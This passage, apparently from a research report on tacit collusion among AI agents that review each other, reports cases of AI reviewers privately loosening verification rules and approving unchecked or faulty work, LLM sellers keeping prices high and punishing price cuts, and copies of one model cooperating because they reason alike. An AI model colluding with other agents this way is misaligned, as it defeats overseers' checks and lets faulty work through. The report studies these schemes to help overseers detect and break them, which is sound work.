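A division does not always hurt customers, however. The price of each product was $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total amount that both firms made of it. From this formula one can work out what different divisions are worth:

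| What each firm makes | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|
| The competitive (Nash) amounts, about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | \$63.33 | \$1,444 |
| 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other | \$70.00 | \$1,800 |
| 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other | \$57.50 | \$1,438 |

In the last row, the firms divide the market almost completely, yet customers pay less than under competition and the firms gain nothing. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the first version of the experiment often settled near those quantities. Such runs are not a scheme. Lin and colleagues conclude that many of the six models in the revised version could divide the market, but that only a few held back production enough to hurt consumers.

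If the firms find the profitable division, they can easily maintain it. A firm that re-enters its partner's market can add 20 units there and earn an extra \$200 for one round, but if competition then returns, it loses \$356 in every later round. By the stability condition, a discount factor of 0.36 is enough to deter re-entry if the partner always notices, which it does because its market share falls. With no difference in ability (both costs at \$50), re-entry earns \$312 and a breakdown costs only \$139 a round, so the firms need a discount factor of 0.69. A difference in ability therefore makes a division easier to maintain as well as to find.

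It is less certain whether the firms would punish re-entry. Lin and colleagues report that firms never re-entered a market they had left, and infer that they feared retaliation. One GPT-4.1 firm wrote a note to watch for it. But a firm run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that returning to a market it had abandoned now looked profitable. Lin and colleagues also did not force a firm to re-enter to see how its partner would respond. Their prompt made division easier to reach, since it told the firms that making none of a product could be justified when its costs were high.

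Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed ones. They rated the collusion as severe in half of the 90 runs without enforcement. Mixed pairs divided the market about as strongly as same-model pairs, whereas mixing models had somewhat reduced collusion in the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues. The difference makes sense, because any two models could work out the same split from the firms' costs without relying on shared habits. The severity rating needs some caution because it measures how far production is split and ignores the price, so the outcome at 80 and 5 units would also count as severe.

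Models find it much harder to divide work when nothing in the task suggests a split. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls within ten steps. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With randomness turned off, the copies never finished, even when the prompt called one of them Leader and the other Follower, since those labels distinguish the copies without assigning balls to either. Copies that tried to predict each other did better, though when they had to avoid their partner's target, they guessed it correctly only about 30% of the time.

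Yuan and colleagues then had each copy work out from the scene what kind of coordination the task needed, and then which part its label gave it. Over all their scenarios, success rose to 99.6%, from 71.1% for copies that predicted each other. The channel between the copies had not changed, so the way a prompt directs a model's reasoning can determine whether it finds a way to divide the task.

Copies of many models have trouble choosing different actions, even for a single round. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a copy of themselves and scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the copies had to differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two most capable models, did far better, so the difficulty may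 fade as models improve.

An overseer can easily see a division by counting who worked on what. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use two standard measures for this, the concentration of each product among firms and the specialisation of each firm. To tell whether the split is harmful, the overseer also needs a price or fault rate to compare with.

### Rotation

Suppose an overseer gives each task to whichever model asks for the smallest computing budget. If the models took turns winning, they could all ask for more than they need. Andrzej Skrzypacz and Hugo Hopenhayn (2004), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, study bidders in a similar position. The bidders cannot talk, and after each auction they learn who won but not what anyone bid. Each bidder privately knows what the current item is worth to it, and that value changes from auction to auction.

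Bidders can police strict rotation if they know only who won each auction, because anyone who wins out of turn has defected. But rotation wastes some of the possible gains, because the bidder whose turn it is may value the item less than the other bidder does. Suppose the item is worth between 0 and 100 to each of two bidders, with every value equally likely. On average, each earns about 17 per auction if they compete, and 25 if they alternate and the winner pays almost nothing. Each would earn 33 if the bidder who valued the item more always got it for almost nothing.

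Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn show that silent bidders can do better than strict rotation but generally cannot capture the whole gain. To beat rotation, the bidders need a rule that whoever wins must then stand back for a while, so that each bids seriously only when it values the item highly. They fall short because bids stay secret, so when both may bid, knowing who won doesn't show whether the winner bid more aggressively than the scheme allows.

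The list of past winners also helps the models start taking turns. Two copies with nothing to distinguish them cannot agree on who goes first, but the first auction settles this by producing a winner. If both then follow the rule "whoever won last time stays out", they alternate perfectly. They still have to choose the same rule and be able to see who won last.

Rotation takes more patience than sharing every round equally. Let $M$ be the whole gain from one round. A participant waiting for its turn can take $M$ now, after which competition leaves everyone with nothing. If it waits, it gets $M$ in the next round and in every second round after that, so two participants keep to the rotation only if

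$$\frac{\delta M}{1-\delta^2} \ge M, \qquad \text{that is, } \delta \ge 0.62$$

Equal sharing between two participants needs a threshold of only 0.5. With three participants, the threshold is 0.75 for rotation and 0.67 for equal sharing. The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment arranged their rotations by chat.

Rotation has the least direct support among language models. The results on division suggest that models would struggle to start a rotation unless past winners were on record. A regular rotation would also be easy to notice. If two models are equally likely to win each task, the chance that ten tasks in a row alternate perfectly is 1 in 512. An overseer who sees such a pattern should first rule out an innocent cause, such as the last winner still being busy with its task. An irregular rotation, like that of the zinc phosphate producers, would probably require the models to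 exchange messages.

### Mutual approval

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game for this scheme in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. In each of ten episodes, two agents each solve their own task, such as looking for a bug in some code, and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the partner's complete log, the record of everything it did with its tools. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the same game in *PROVE* and report that a log usually runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, while five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters carry about 1,000. The complete log never fits in the messages, so the rule always requires rejection.

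Across ten models, in 93.6% of runs, both agents accepted anyway in at least one episode. The rate per episode varied much more. On ten of the task sequences, both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Google's Gemma 4 31B and in 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The feedback explains most of this. Each agent earns 10 points for correctly judging its partner's work, and another 10 if the partner correctly judges the agent's work. In the runs that Luo and colleagues examined, the work was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule and rejects is repeatedly told that it was wrong. Accepting blindly earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while rejecting earns 1.3.

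When both agents always accept, each earns about 17.4 points per episode. If one of them goes back to the rule, both drop to 10. The payoff from defecting, $d$, is therefore lower than the payoff from the scheme, $c$, so the scheme meets the stability condition without any patience, monitoring or punishment. Consistent with this, an agent in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) that had learned to accept often kept accepting beside a partner that always refused.

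"Collusion" therefore slightly overstates what happens, since each agent does what its own reward favours and would do the same if its partner were honest. The agents had stopped checking, but they did not knowingly pass bad work. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faults, agents that had been approving each other accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The lack of checking still lets wrong work past the overseer. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, 10.5% of an untrained model's verdicts accepted wrong work when the log could not fit, and following the rule would have brought that to zero.

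The agents exchanged messages, so the game does not cleanly test coordination without communication. Some pairs agreed explicitly. One agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pointed out that full logs would not fit and proposed that both accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable. In other runs, an agent relaxed the rule privately, in the notes it wrote to itself after each episode, and then began to accept.

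Cahyono sorted 45 pairs whose mutual approval had formed, 15 from each of three models:

| Model | Began with an explicit agreement | Began with private relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5 | 10 |

So four fifths of the pairs needed no agreement. The private notes support this reading. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, and all 100 running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. A Claude agent that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 97% of the time after writing such a note, and never without one.

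Even in the runs without an agreement, the agents sent each other short summaries of their work and often cited them as grounds for accepting. Closing the channel completely would remove that justification, but the reward would still favour accepting, so mutual approval would probably still form, perhaps more slowly. The reward does seem necessary to start it. Cahyono ran 15 pairs of each model for ten episodes without any reward, and no pair ever approved each other's work.

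An overseer who rewards reviewers for finding faults, as in the earlier example of two code reviewers, tempts them to defect. But each reviewer sees the verdict on its own work, so it can easily detect a defection and punish it by reporting its partner, at least if verdicts carry the reviewer's name. Copies of the same model might cooperate even without this threat. In one-round prisoner's dilemmas, where there is no later round for punishment, Sinishaw and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna got about half of the available gain from cooperating with a copy of itself, and most smaller models got between a fifth and two thirds. Superrationality could explain this, but so could a general tendency to cooperate.

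How visible mutual approval is depends on the rule. Where the rule demands evidence, the overseer can check whether the evidence arrived before the approval. Luo and colleagues do this with a short program that looks for the text of the log in the messages. Where there is no such rule, approving sound work unchecked looks exactly like approving it honestly, and only the verdicts on faulty work tell them apart. Luo and colleagues' untrained model rejected just 25% of the defective work it received. (Later sections deal with how long the habit persists and with training against it.)

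### When the overseer assigns the work

Real cartels liked territories largely because a firm could see an intruder without anyone's help. That advantage shrinks when AI models review each other, because each model also directly sees the verdict on its own work. Unlike a cartel's customers, an overseer can also take a participant's territory away if it governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this arrangement singular governance.

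A division of duties is a scheme when the duties overlap and the models ignore the overlap. For example, two reviewers may both be required to check all of the code, but each reports faults only in the half it usually handles. A division that the overseer ordered is not a scheme.

Reassignment does the most harm to a division based on precedent. If each model has learned to stay out of particular files, a swap puts it in charge of those files and any faults its partner left there. But a rule such as "leave alone whatever the other now holds" still works after any number of swaps. In the market run by Lin and colleagues, the equivalent rule would be for each firm to make whichever product currently costs it less. Costs stayed fixed throughout each run, so the results can't show which kind of rule the firms had adopted.

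When a model is reassigned and finds faults in its predecessor's work, it can report them or keep quiet, and keeping quiet amounts to mutual approval. Frequent reassignment therefore either ends a division or makes it depend on mutual approval. This is one reason to worry more about mutual approval than about division.

The overseer can also give some files to both reviewers. Suppose each honest reviewer finds 60% of the faults, independently of the other. Both should then report about 43% of the faults that either reports. If the reviewers have divided the files between them, they will both report almost none of the same faults. With honest reviewers, the chance that ten reported faults would include none found by both is about 0.4%. Honest reviewers with very different strengths would also overlap less, so the overseer should first measure their overlap on files outside both reviewers'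 usual areas.

For these reasons, the preference for territories probably doesn't hold when an overseer reassigns work often. It may well hold when models choose their own tasks, or when the overseer assigns each model a part of the code and never changes the assignment.

### Ranking the schemes

The ranking below starts with the most worrying scheme and assumes two similar models that review each other's work and share a record of past rounds. Entries marked "Experiment" have support from a test with language models, while those marked "Inference" rest on theory, evidence about people or firms, or reasoning from a related experiment.

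| Scheme | Reached without messages? | Can partners see defection? | Can they punish it? | Can the overseer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual approval | Probably; most pairs needed no agreement, but all exchanged short messages (inference) | Yes, if verdicts carry names (inference) | Yes, by rejecting in return, though ordinary rewards can make this unnecessary (inference) | Yes, where a rule demands evidence (experiment); otherwise only on faulty work (inference) |
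| 2. Division | Yes, if costs or skills suggest a split (experiment); labels alone often fail (experiment) | Yes, from shares or logs (inference) | Probably, by entering the other's area (inference) | The split, yes (experiment); whether it does harm, only with a benchmark (inference) |
| 3. Common restraint | Often, in small groups (experiment) | Only if actions are on record (inference) | They can, but prompted models rarely do (experiment) | Only against a known level of honest work (inference) |
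| 4. Rotation | Perhaps, if past winners are on record (inference) | Yes, from the winner's name (inference) | Yes, but it takes more patience than equal sharing (inference) | Yes, if turns are regular (inference) |

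## Finding out what holds the coordination together

Cartel theory assumes that members keep to a scheme because they expect punishment if they break it. AI models can also coordinate without that threat. Copies of one model may make the same choices because they work the same way, or each model may follow a fixed rule that happens to benefit the others. The overseer sees the same agreement in all three cases, but removing the threat of punishment may not affect coordination that comes from similarity or fixed rules.

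### Three explanations

Two copies of one model that review each other's code might approve each other's faulty code for many rounds because of enforcement, similarity or habit. Under enforcement, each copy approves faulty code because its partner would respond to a report by reporting it too, and the stability condition holds. Under similarity, each copy expects its partner to make the same choice it does. Under habit, each copy follows a rule such as "approve code that runs" and would follow it with any partner.

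The three explanations predict different responses when the overseer changes something:

| Change | Enforcement | Similarity | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer makes one reviewer report a fault | The partner reports more, so the report doesn't pay | Little response, unless the report makes the partner seem less alike | No response |
| Reviewers stop seeing each other's verdicts | The scheme fails | No change | No change |
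| Only the current round counts | The scheme fails | No change | No change |
| Each reviewer learns that its partner is a different model | No change, if the partner still punishes | The scheme weakens | No change |

Coordination based on similarity is easy to confuse with coordination based on habit, because two copies with the same habit also act alike. The difference is that a copy relying on similarity chooses according to who its partner is.

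### Copies that reason alike

Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, addressed his argument for superrationality to groups of rational thinkers who all face the same problem. If reason leads one of them to cooperate, he argued in a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, "it will guide everyone to say C" (cooperate). He claimed only that rational thinkers all reason alike, not that one thinker's choice causes the others' choices.

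Two theories of rational choice lead to different conclusions about this argument. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only the effects of its choice. Its choice doesn't affect what its copy decides, so it should defect. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also counts what its choice is evidence of. If it decides to cooperate, its copy will probably cooperate too, and that gives it a reason to cooperate.

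In the earlier example, each reviewer gets 6 if both pass faults and 2 if both report them. If only one reports, it gets 10 and its partner gets nothing. By causal reasoning a reviewer should report, since that pays more whatever the partner does. Now suppose a reviewer reasons evidentially and thinks that its partner will make the same choice with probability $s$ and the opposite choice otherwise. Passing faults is then better if

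$$6s > 2s + 10(1-s), \qquad \text{that is, } s > 0.71$$

The threshold depends on what the reviewer expects a partner to do if it doesn't follow the reviewer's lead. If such a partner would report regardless, reporting is always worth 2, and passing faults is better when $s$ exceeds one third.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason this way. It had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell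 to zero above that.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them did the evidential calculation. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning texts contained superrational arguments. Nearly all the models gave their own payoff as an important reason, and few mentioned the joint total. This counts against the idea that the models simply like to cooperate, which could also have explained the cooperation Sinishaw and colleagues found between copies.

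The models' beliefs about similarity seem to matter more than how similar they really are. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read the other player's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they tended to rate it as very similar to their own, and they cooperated more consistently than when they were given computed scores. An overseer who pairs different models therefore can't assume they will see each other as different.

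Similar reasoning makes two copies choose the same thing, but not necessarily the thing that serves their joint interest. Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini would still match if both defected, and so would two reviewers that always check honestly. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies that reason from their similarity will settle on the best outcome available to players who all use the same strategy. For mutual approval, that may also be the best joint outcome, but it doesn't help the copies divide work, because they then have to act differently.

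### Programs that check for likeness

A participant can also cooperate only when it has evidence that its partner is like it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who each submit a computer program to play a one-round game for them. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though there is only one round.

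This avoids the dispute in decision theory, because the players choose programs independently and don't have to treat their own choice as evidence of the other's. It also combines similarity with enforcement, since each program punishes any partner that differs from it. But it doesn't guarantee the best joint outcome, because Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support, in a single round, much the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows in infinitely repeated games.

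*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls equilibria that depend on matching source code very brittle, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a blank line would defect against each other. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they would pass a matching test if they could run it, but a language model normally can't read its partner's weights. UK AISI lists as an open question how much agents need to see of one another before they can cooperate.

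*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies programs that see only a noisy measure of how much they differ, and this one number may be enough to sustain coordination. In the paper's simplest example, each of two players chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference is no larger than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

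If both thresholds are 1, the measured difference never exceeds them and both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to $1-x$, with $x$ no more than one half. Its program now defects with probability $2x$, because its threshold is lower and the gap is wider. The wider gap also makes its partner defect with probability $x$. Each defection of its own gains the player 1, and each defection by the partner costs it 3, so its expected payoff is

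$$3 + 2x - 3x = 3 - x$$

A player who makes the change lowers its own payoff, so neither player wants to make it. But any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. If both choose 0.5, their programs cooperate half the time and neither player can gain by changing alone. In other equilibria, both programs always defect.

Training doesn't easily reach the cooperative equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of small neural networks learn a more complex version of the game by adapting to each other. All 26 pairs that started from random settings ended at or very near mutual defection. A network gains nothing from cooperating with similar partners unless its partner already does the same, so neither network was rewarded for starting. The researchers then pretrained other networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents.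 Of 28 such pairs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. Language models may not need this preparation, since most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested already cooperated with a partner they believed to be similar.

### Learning programs that punish

The strongest evidence of enforcement without messages comes from simple pricing programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied two sellers that learned prices by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has done in each situation. Each seller had 15 prices to choose from, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 225 situations. The sellers started with no knowledge of the market and often tried prices at random. They eventually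 earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought, depending on the learning settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a seller may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single round and let the other follow its learned strategy. When both had settled at 1.78, the other seller cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. After a small forced cut, both sellers then charged less than the forced price, which would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their usual prices. In most cases prices recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the seller that made it, usually by 3 to 4%.

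Prices also fell when punishment was impossible or pointless. Sellers that couldn't remember past prices earned little more than competitive profits. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the sellers' share of the collusive gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12%. By contrast, in a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, cited by Calvano and colleagues, learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Those programs couldn't have been enforcing collusion, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

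Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn all this, far more than a pair of reviewers is likely to get. But a language model, unlike a Q-learning seller, doesn't have to start from nothing.

### Language models that write about price wars

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of two sellers in nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each seller saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. The prompt asked it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was a computer. One version of the prompt repeated the importance of profit, and another pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but were higher with the profit version, where the sellers together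 earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. The researchers report similar results with GPT-5.2.

To find out whether fear of punishment kept prices up, Fish and colleagues reset the market to earlier rounds and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. Worry about price wars can therefore raise prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' original plans mentioned one.

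This shows what a seller does when its plans mention retaliation, but not whether its competitor would retaliate. Fish and colleagues used past prices to examine that. After a competitor lowered its price by one unit, a seller's next price was lower by about 0.10 units with the profit version and 0.02 with the other. They interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment.

But a seller may follow a price cut without meaning to punish, because its own most profitable price has fallen. Tran and Yu calculate that a seller interested only in the current round's profit would follow 29 to 44% of a cut in this market. A response of 10% is therefore hardly evidence of punishment, although the two estimates come from different methods and aren't strictly comparable. Tran and Yu also told a model to ignore the future, which left it no reason to punish, and still found a response of 0.21 in its past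 prices.

### Forcing a defection

Tran and Yu adapted Calvano and colleagues' test to language models. These are harder to test because they can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Tran and Yu copy the market along with the sellers' histories, their notes and the random seeds for all later answers. They then force one seller to cut its price in the copy. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one has to charge 1.63 for a round, a competitor that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still 1.81 in the original.

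Because the two versions share random seeds, any difference between them should come from the cut. When Tran and Yu made copies without a cut, the competitor's answers were identical in 94 to 98% of cases for a model run on their own machines, but in only 23 to 45% through OpenAI's online service, where the seeds don't fully fix the output. This mismatch makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but doesn't bias them.

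A competitor's response to a price cut counts as enforcement only if the competitor lowers its own price by more than a seller interested only in current profit would, and the seller that cut first ends up no better off. Tran and Yu checked that the test detects sellers they had told to punish price cuts. They also ran it on agents that had no reason to punish, such as sellers told that only the current round counts.

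They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different partners using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more. After training, they paired each model with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut. The table shows typical results, with profits and gains measured relative to the competitive profit from one round.

| Training partner | Price with a copy | Profit | Share of the cut that the copy followed | Gain from the cut |
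|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Cost plus 0.50 | 1.05 | None | −0.08 |
| A seller that repeats the model's last price | Twice cost | 1.50 | None | +0.39 |
| A seller that often cheats | Twice cost | 1.49 | All | −0.18 |

The model that trained with its own copy learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. The model that trained with the copying seller, which matched every price cut one round later, learned that cuts don't pay, but it never learned to punish them. When two copies of this second model were paired, each could have profited by undercutting the other. Their high price fails the stability condition, but it lasted because neither copy tried anything else. Both kept the habit they had learned from punishment in training, even though cuts would no longer be punished.

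The cheating seller charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25% in about half the rounds. The model that trained with it learned to match these cuts because matching was the most profitable response it had found. Two copies that match each other's cuts also punish each other for cutting. The prices and profits in the last two rows of the table are almost identical, so only the forced cut shows which pair enforces its high price.

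Even the enforcement depended on the random seed. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheating seller nine times with different seeds. The copies kept prices high in seven runs, but a 10% price cut was unprofitable in only four of these. In the other three, the copies took turns making the cut, and it was profitable. In the remaining two runs, the copies undercut each other until the high price collapsed. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79%.

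The market's demand formula shows why the result was so close. Suppose both sellers charge twice cost, one of them cuts its price for a round, and the other matches the cut one round later. At a discount factor of 0.95, the cut has these effects:

| Size of the cut | Gain in the first round | Loss in the second round | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
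| 20% | 0.42 | 0.81 | −0.39 |

Matching a price cut easily deters large cuts but not small ones, and a 10% cut roughly breaks even. A price war, in which the punisher goes well below the cheater's price, would deter more. It would also have stopped the cheating seller for ten rounds at a time, so the model would have profited from learning it. The model didn't learn it in any of the nine runs, because in each run it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the training, the model learned to wage them, but mostly only in situations like those where they had inserted them. Q-learning sellers, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience.

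Learning can also produce restraint by accident. In a simulated market, Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders held back almost as much as a cartel would. Yet a trader that traded more aggressively profited, and its competitor never responded. The traders had stopped placing aggressive orders because bad luck had made those orders look unprofitable.

Among the pricing models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. A further test showed that many of the others relied on habit. Multiplying all the amounts of money by ten should not have changed the sellers' position between competition and monopoly, but it did in six of seven tests with open-weight models.

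GPT-5.2 punished price cuts because its goal included future rounds. In one market with cartel-like prices, Tran and Yu changed the goal stated in its prompt so that only the current round counted. GPT-5.2 then followed only 40% of a price cut, about what a seller with no interest in the future would do, even though its notes still told it to match cuts. Someone who read only the notes would have wrongly concluded that it was still punishing. Open-weight models also wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them retaliated.

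All of this evidence comes from market games, and the trained models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models, or models that train together for longer, may learn to punish more reliably. Nobody appears to have run the same test on models that review each other's work, where defecting means reporting a real fault.

### Choosing a remedy

An overseer should find out which explanation applies before choosing a remedy. Stopping reviewers from seeing each other's verdicts can break a scheme that depends on enforcement, because it lowers $q$. It doesn't change a habit, because a reviewer acting out of habit ignores what its partner does. Raising the reward for honest reports may not change a habit either, at least not straight away. The sellers that had learned to be deterred passed up a gain of 0.39 in every round. More training or a different prompt is more likely to help, though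 some habits outlast the reward that created them. If similarity explains the coordination, the overseer can pair a model with one that it doesn't regard as similar.

To adapt the forced-defection test to reviewers, an overseer could copy a review session midway, replace one approval in the copy with a correct report of a fault, and continue both versions with the same random seeds. If the partner then reports more faults in the first reviewer's work than in the original session, it may be punishing the report. But an honest reviewer might also become stricter after being reminded that the code contains faults. To measure the effect of the reminder, the overseer could make another copy and report the same fault itself. The overseer should also vary the severity of the reported fault, since a partner may respond only to serious complaints.

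If the partner doesn't respond, similarity and habit remain as possible explanations. The overseer can then run the session twice more, telling the reviewers in one run that they are the same model and in the other that they are different models. If the number of faults they pass changes between the runs, that points to similarity; otherwise, it points to habit. Both runs need to mention the partner's identity, because some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested became more cooperative as soon as the prompt mentioned similarity.

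## Limiting what models see, remember and share

An overseer decides which models work together, what each can see of the others' conduct, and how long they remember it. These arrangements are easier to change than a model's training, and changing them can remove something a scheme needs, such as a way to notice defections. But honest reviewers use records of past conduct to learn from their mistakes and avoid repeating one another's work. Competition authorities face a similar choice about how much firms should know about each other, and the Danish authority made a bad one.

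### When sellers learned more about each other

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to give individual buyers large secret discounts off their list prices. In 1993 the competition authority decided to publish the prices 18 plants had actually charged, hoping that buyers would shop around and push prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices instead rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2%.

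The rise was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city. The authority released the January 1994 figures on 8 April and the April figures on 5 July. Between April and July, four plants that together supplied most of the local market raised their prices by 20 to 25%, and prices then stayed at about that level. The gap between a plant's price and the local average, which had been as much as 30%, shrank to between 2 and 4%, and the deepest discounts disappeared.

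The recovery in construction at the time probably doesn't explain the price rise. Concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, the industry had plenty of spare capacity, and the price of cement was falling. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions without publication. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

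The three-month delay did not prevent the rise. At an interest rate of 8% a year, delaying a punishment by three months makes it only about 2% weaker as a deterrent. The source of the figures may have mattered more than the delay. The industry's own trade association did not collect prices, and Albaek and colleagues suggest that firms which gave secret discounts would also have lied about them. The authority supplied a reliable record that the firms could not have produced themselves, and an overseer's log of who reported which fault could give models a similar record. Verified records of past conduct raised prices only slightly in the laboratory experiment by Freitag and co-authors, but the Danish case is a reason to be more cautious about sharing such records than that result suggests.

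Container shipping lines shared their intentions instead of their past prices. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) describes how 14 lines announced price increases on routes from the Far East to Europe, in seven to twelve rounds a year between 2009 and 2015. On 26 September 2012, two lines announced increases of \$525 and \$505 per standard container from 1 November. Within a month, twelve more lines announced increases of \$500 to \$550 from the same date. The announcements were not binding, so a line could see whether the others followed and then postpone or change its increase. This let it test a higher price with little risk of losing customers.

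The Commission did not find that the lines had broken the law, but it made them keep promises listed in a press release, *Antitrust* (2016). For three years, they had to stop announcing price increases without giving the full price. They could still announce full prices up to 31 days ahead, roughly when customers start to book, but could not then charge more than they had announced. Customers still got the information they needed, and the lines could no longer announce a tentative increase and then withdraw it.

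An overseer could apply the same rule to a shared task board. If reviewers can post which files they plan to check closely, they can use those posts to learn each other's intentions. The overseer could remove the posts or require each reviewer to follow the plan it posted.

### Hiding what a partner did

Hiding each model's actions from its partners lowers $q$, the chance that a partner notices a defection. A model needs to know what was wrong with its code, but not who found it, so an overseer can pass on the complaint without the reviewer's name. With only two models, this achieves nothing unless some other check also produces complaints, because each model knows who its reviewer is. The wording of a complaint may also reveal who wrote it.

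In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two sellers that could see each other's past prices ended up charging 22% above the competitive level. When one seller could see only its own prices, sales and profits, prices ended 7% above that level. In a typical run, the seller without the data held its price at \$1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to go higher. The rival inferred that it was getting no response and settled just below, at \$1.55. This fits the stability condition, under which a scheme fails if even one participant can defect unnoticed.

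Hiding the data had a weaker effect with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 42% above it, so about three quarters of the increase remained. A seller can still infer something about its rival from its own sales, and it may charge a high price by default. Hiding a partner's actions doesn't change that default, or stop copies of a model from coordinating by predicting that they will choose alike.

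The main drawback is that reviewers who can't see one another's reports may spend their time on the same faults. The overseer can limit this by removing duplicates after the reviews are in. Hiding the wrong information can also help a scheme, as Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of two local monopolists showed. The overseer should therefore hide who reported a fault before hiding the reward for a report.

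### Pooling and delaying feedback

Pooling complaints makes it harder for a model to tell a defection from bad luck. Suppose five colleagues each review four of a model's 20 pieces of code, and ordinary tests raise complaints about a fifth of all pieces. The overseer tells the model only the total number of complaints. If nobody defects, the expected total is four. If one colleague defects by reporting faults in two pieces, the expected total rises to 5.6, but even without a defection, there would be six or more complaints about 20% of the time. Even when the total suggests a defection, it doesn't show which of the five to punish.

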